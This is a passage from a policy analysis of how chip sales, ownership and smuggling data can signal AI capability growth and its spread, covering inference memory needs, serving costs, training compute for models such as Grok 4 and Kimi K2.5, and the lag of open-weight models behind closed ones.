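This is a strong argument against using chip counts alone, but compute still matters. Researchers need chips to find and test better algorithms, and a more efficient algorithm lets every existing chip do more. Some gains may also be specific to one benchmark. A tripled score on a set of puzzles doesn't mean the model is three times as useful for biology or hacking, so evaluators still have to test those abilities directly.

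Another complaint is that peak speed overstates useful work. When Epoch AI fitted its inference calculation to real tests, it found that chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. An error in speed makes an agent count wrong by the same proportion. It matters less for growth, because a constant shortfall cancels out when one year's compute is divided by another's. Even if OpenAI's average efficiency had halved between 2023 and 2025, its useful compute would have grown more than eightfold.

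Delays are a more serious problem for the figures on developers. Epoch AI first released them on 3 September 2026, eight months after the latest date they covered. If a developer's compute quadruples every year, it grows about 2.5-fold in eight months, so the figures were already badly out of date when they came out.

Sales data arrives much sooner. Epoch AI updated its chip sales data on 24 November 2026, about a month after Nvidia's latest quarter ended. Chips usually take one or two quarters to come into use, so sales data can show a few months ahead how much the world's running compute will grow. It doesn't show which developer will use the chips, so it is better for anticipating a general increase in AI activity than a breakthrough at a particular company.

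A timely warning about one developer would require regular figures on its research compute, preferably split into training, experiments and internal agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking related quantities, including capital's share of AI research spending. A rapid shift in a company's research budget from staff to chips could be a sign that AI was taking over more of the work. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* cautions that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, but still recommends collecting such indicators more systematically.

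Anthropic evidently has some of this information already. Raj reports that Anthropic said about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work during one week in July 2026, which it could only have calculated by dividing its research compute by purpose. It published that percentage voluntarily but did not publish the total number of chip-hours.

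## What this data adds to warnings of AI spreading to more actors

A new AI capability usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer can watch for misuse and cut off customers. The capability has spread once other actors can use it without that developer's permission. An actor might run a downloaded model for its own use, serve one to many users, or train a comparable model itself. Running a model can take as few as eight chips, while training one can take more than 200,000, so chip data can be informative about training even when it is useless for tracking private use.

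### Running a model

To run an open-weight model, an actor needs enough memory to hold its parameters:

$$\text{memory} = \text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H200 has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB. The model just fits, leaving 128 GB for the text it is processing.

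The machine costs about $240,000–330,000 at the chip prices used earlier, plus 38% for the rest of the server. Renting eight chips at $2 an hour each costs $16 an hour.

The server counts as only eight H100e. The 90% interval for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100e wide, equivalent to more than 160,000 of these servers, so national estimates can't detect an actor that buys one. Public procurement records occasionally reveal such purchases. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in Chinese records, enough to fill seven eight-chip servers, and most of the universities and institutes that bought them have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

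Some newer models need more memory. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte each, they would not fit in the H200 server. Moonshot distributes them in a 4-bit format, which still takes up about 1,560 GB and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Eight GB300s equal about 20 H100e, still far too few to show up in any national total.

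A small amount of computing can be enough to do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, enough to rent the eight-chip server for about two and a half days.

### Serving many users

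The number of chips needed to serve a model depends as much on how people use it as on how many people there are. Meta's 85,000 employees, who used 60 trillion tokens in one month, are a useful example of heavy users. Their use averages about 23 million tokens a second. If they all used a model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2.6, and the chips ran at 10% of their peak speed, the service would need

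$$\frac{2 \times 32 \times 10^9 \times 23.1 \times 10^6}{1.979 \times 10^{15} \times 0.10} \approx 7{,}500 \text{ H100e}$$

The service would need only about 1,200 chips if they ran at 65% of peak speed, as Epoch AI's example of an efficient rack implies. Both chip counts are for average demand, so the service would need more at busy times.

These employees averaged about 23.5 million tokens a day each. The same chips could serve 20 million people using 100,000 tokens a day each. By the lower-efficiency estimate, a Chinese company could serve about 2 million such users from a foreign data centre without exceeding the American limit of 758 H100s.

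At CoreWeave's power per chip, 7,500 H100s need about 11 MW, so the service could fit in one of many ordinary data centres without standing out. Customs records could reveal the chips in a country that had hardly any AI chips before, but in China they would be less than 1% of the chips that companies own. National chip data can therefore help show whether a country could run a popular AI service within its borders, but it rarely identifies a new provider.

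### Training a comparable model

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several models that reached similar scores on its Capabilities Index. The next table converts these estimates into the number of H100s needed for a 90-day run at 25% of the chip's 16-bit peak.

| Model | Released | Index score | Training compute | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 260,000 |
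| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 34,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 3,000 |

Epoch AI calls the first two compute estimates speculative. The result for Grok 4 is at least plausible, because xAI had about 203,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024. Those chips could have finished the run in 115 days, well before the release in July.

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's score six months later with about one eighty-sixth of the training compute. Part of the difference may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Kimi's developer, of doing this without permission. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in Kimi K3, the successor to K2.5, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Whatever the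 reason, an actor may need far fewer chips to match last year's best model than the company that built it needed.

The 3,000 chips cover only one successful run. A developer also needs chips for experiments and failed runs, so its total could easily be several times higher. Even 10,000 H100s would be only 0.05% of the world's chips, and none of the public datasets would reliably show that a new company had them.

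Chip data is much better at identifying actors that could repeat the largest runs. Only a few named companies own or rent 260,000 H100e, and a cluster of that size needs nearly 400 MW, so it is hard to hide from satellites. A run the size of GPT-5's is an intermediate case, since it needs about 50 MW. The data can't identify individual Chinese companies, because the ownership estimates group them together.

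### How quickly open-weight models catch up

To run a model, an actor needs its parameters as well as hardware, so a count of chips has to be combined with a measure of how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated this lag at four months, or eight points on its index. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, got a similar result in September from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The lag is often longer in tests of particular skills.

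| What the tests measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla, September 2026 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Hacking | 4–7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

The fourth row comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Leading open-weight models were four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. In AISI's tests from 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

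The four-month figure is less precise than it looks. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 more than eight months apart, and the difference between their scores is also about eight points. Public benchmarks may also underestimate how far open models are behind, by almost a factor of two compared with private benchmarks, according to *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong. But the private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores.

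A single number also doesn't show large differences between skills. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

The number of inference chips is more informative about how widely an AI ability could spread when open models are only slightly behind closed ones. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January. If open models are four months behind, anyone with suitable hardware could have the ability by May. If they are three years behind, that hardware alone won't provide the ability for those three years, and the main actors to watch in that time are the few that could train such a model themselves.

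But when the lag is short and eight chips are enough, very many actors can run the model. The number of chips is then a better guide to how many copies could run at once than to who has the ability. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. After a developer releases the parameters, it can't take them back or monitor private copies, and users can often remove the safeguards.

The lag also depends on an actor's hardware. Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla's data, reports that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on another index, run by the research firm Artificial Analysis. The best open model that fits on one server was 10 points behind, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 behind. An actor with one server is therefore probably more than four months behind.

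The gap may have widened since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* puts the difference between the leading closed and open models at 18 points in late November, and projects that the lag could reach nine months. But Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the meantime, so the three-point and 18-point gaps aren't directly comparable.

### What smuggled chips could support

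Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about 3% of the world's stock and slightly more than xAI had when it was one of the leading American developers. The next table shows how many 90-day training runs the smuggled chips could support at once, if their owners used them for nothing else and had them in suitable clusters.

| Smuggled chips (H100e) | Runs the size of Kimi K2.5's | Runs the size of GPT-5's | Runs the size of Grok 4's |
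|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low end) | about 100 | 8 | 1 |
| 660,000 (median) | about 220 | 19 | 2 |
| 1.6 million (high end) | about 530 | 47 | 6 |

The median number of smuggled chips would also fill more than 80,000 servers, each able to run a large open-weight model. Epoch AI notes that at the high end of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

The comparison with xAI is misleading in one important way, because xAI kept nearly all its chips in two data centres and could use them together. According to Epoch AI, it was also the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used. By contrast, nobody outside China knows how many owners the smuggled chips have, or how many of them are used in large clusters.

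The buyer in the $120 million order of 2,400 H100s mentioned earlier was reportedly a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The chips could have done a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about 113 days, but the company may have wanted them for something much more ordinary, or may have been buying them for another company.

Whether smuggling spreads AI to more actors depends on who ended up with the chips. If Alibaba and ByteDance got most of them, smuggling strengthened companies that already had many chips, and the number of capable actors hardly changed. If thousands of small firms got them, many more actors could run models privately, but few could train a large one. The estimate of 660,000 is compatible with both cases, so it is poor evidence of how far AI has spread within China, though it is good evidence of the country's capacity.

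### Rented chips and efficient models

Some critics of chip counts would say that ownership matters less than rented access and better algorithms. Moonshot is a strong example. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. It rents the computing power for training and prefers foreign providers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot could therefore become a leading developer without appearing in the ownership data or in the user estimates, which cover only American companies.

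The amounts of compute involved were probably small by world standards. Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. If the deal was for one year at $2–4.50 per H100e-hour, it would have provided roughly 3,800 to 8,600 H100e. That is more than enough for a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, but less than 0.05% of the world's stock.

The new American rule on remote access changes who can use the chips but not how many there are. Bloomberg has reported excess capacity in Asia since the rule took effect, according to Tom's Hardware.

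More efficient models also make figures on the stock of AI chips harder to interpret. Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on a model with 750 billion parameters and says it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, a server that was too small for a leading model last year might be able to run an equally good one now.

These are good reasons not to treat a country's stock as a measure of what each of its companies can do, but the number of chips still matters. Every rented chip is part of someone's stock, so the total limits how much companies can rent. Efficiency also makes a large stock more valuable. Z.ai still wants a bigger model and designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters.

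Moonshot's expectations also suggest that efficiency can't fully replace chips. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that losing all foreign computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, and that capacity available in China couldn't make up the shortfall.

Chinese companies own over 1 million H100e, and Kimi K2.5 needed the equivalent of only 3,000 for three months, but a larger model needs more. If Moonshot increased both the active parameters and the training data in proportion to Kimi K3's total size, training K3 would have taken about 24,000 H100s for 90 days. Many of the chips in China are also unavailable to Moonshot because other companies need them, and some are poorly suited to training. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to provide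 enough capacity for training. He expects the effects to vary, because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than developers that also train on Chinese hardware.

The next Kimi model, K4, will be a partial test of how much rented chips matter. At Moonshot's usual pace, it would come out around January 2027, but the same person thinks it could slip to around mid-2027. A delay would fit the view that Moonshot can't easily replace foreign chips, but wouldn't prove it, because OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder over the same period, and that has reportedly slowed Moonshot too.
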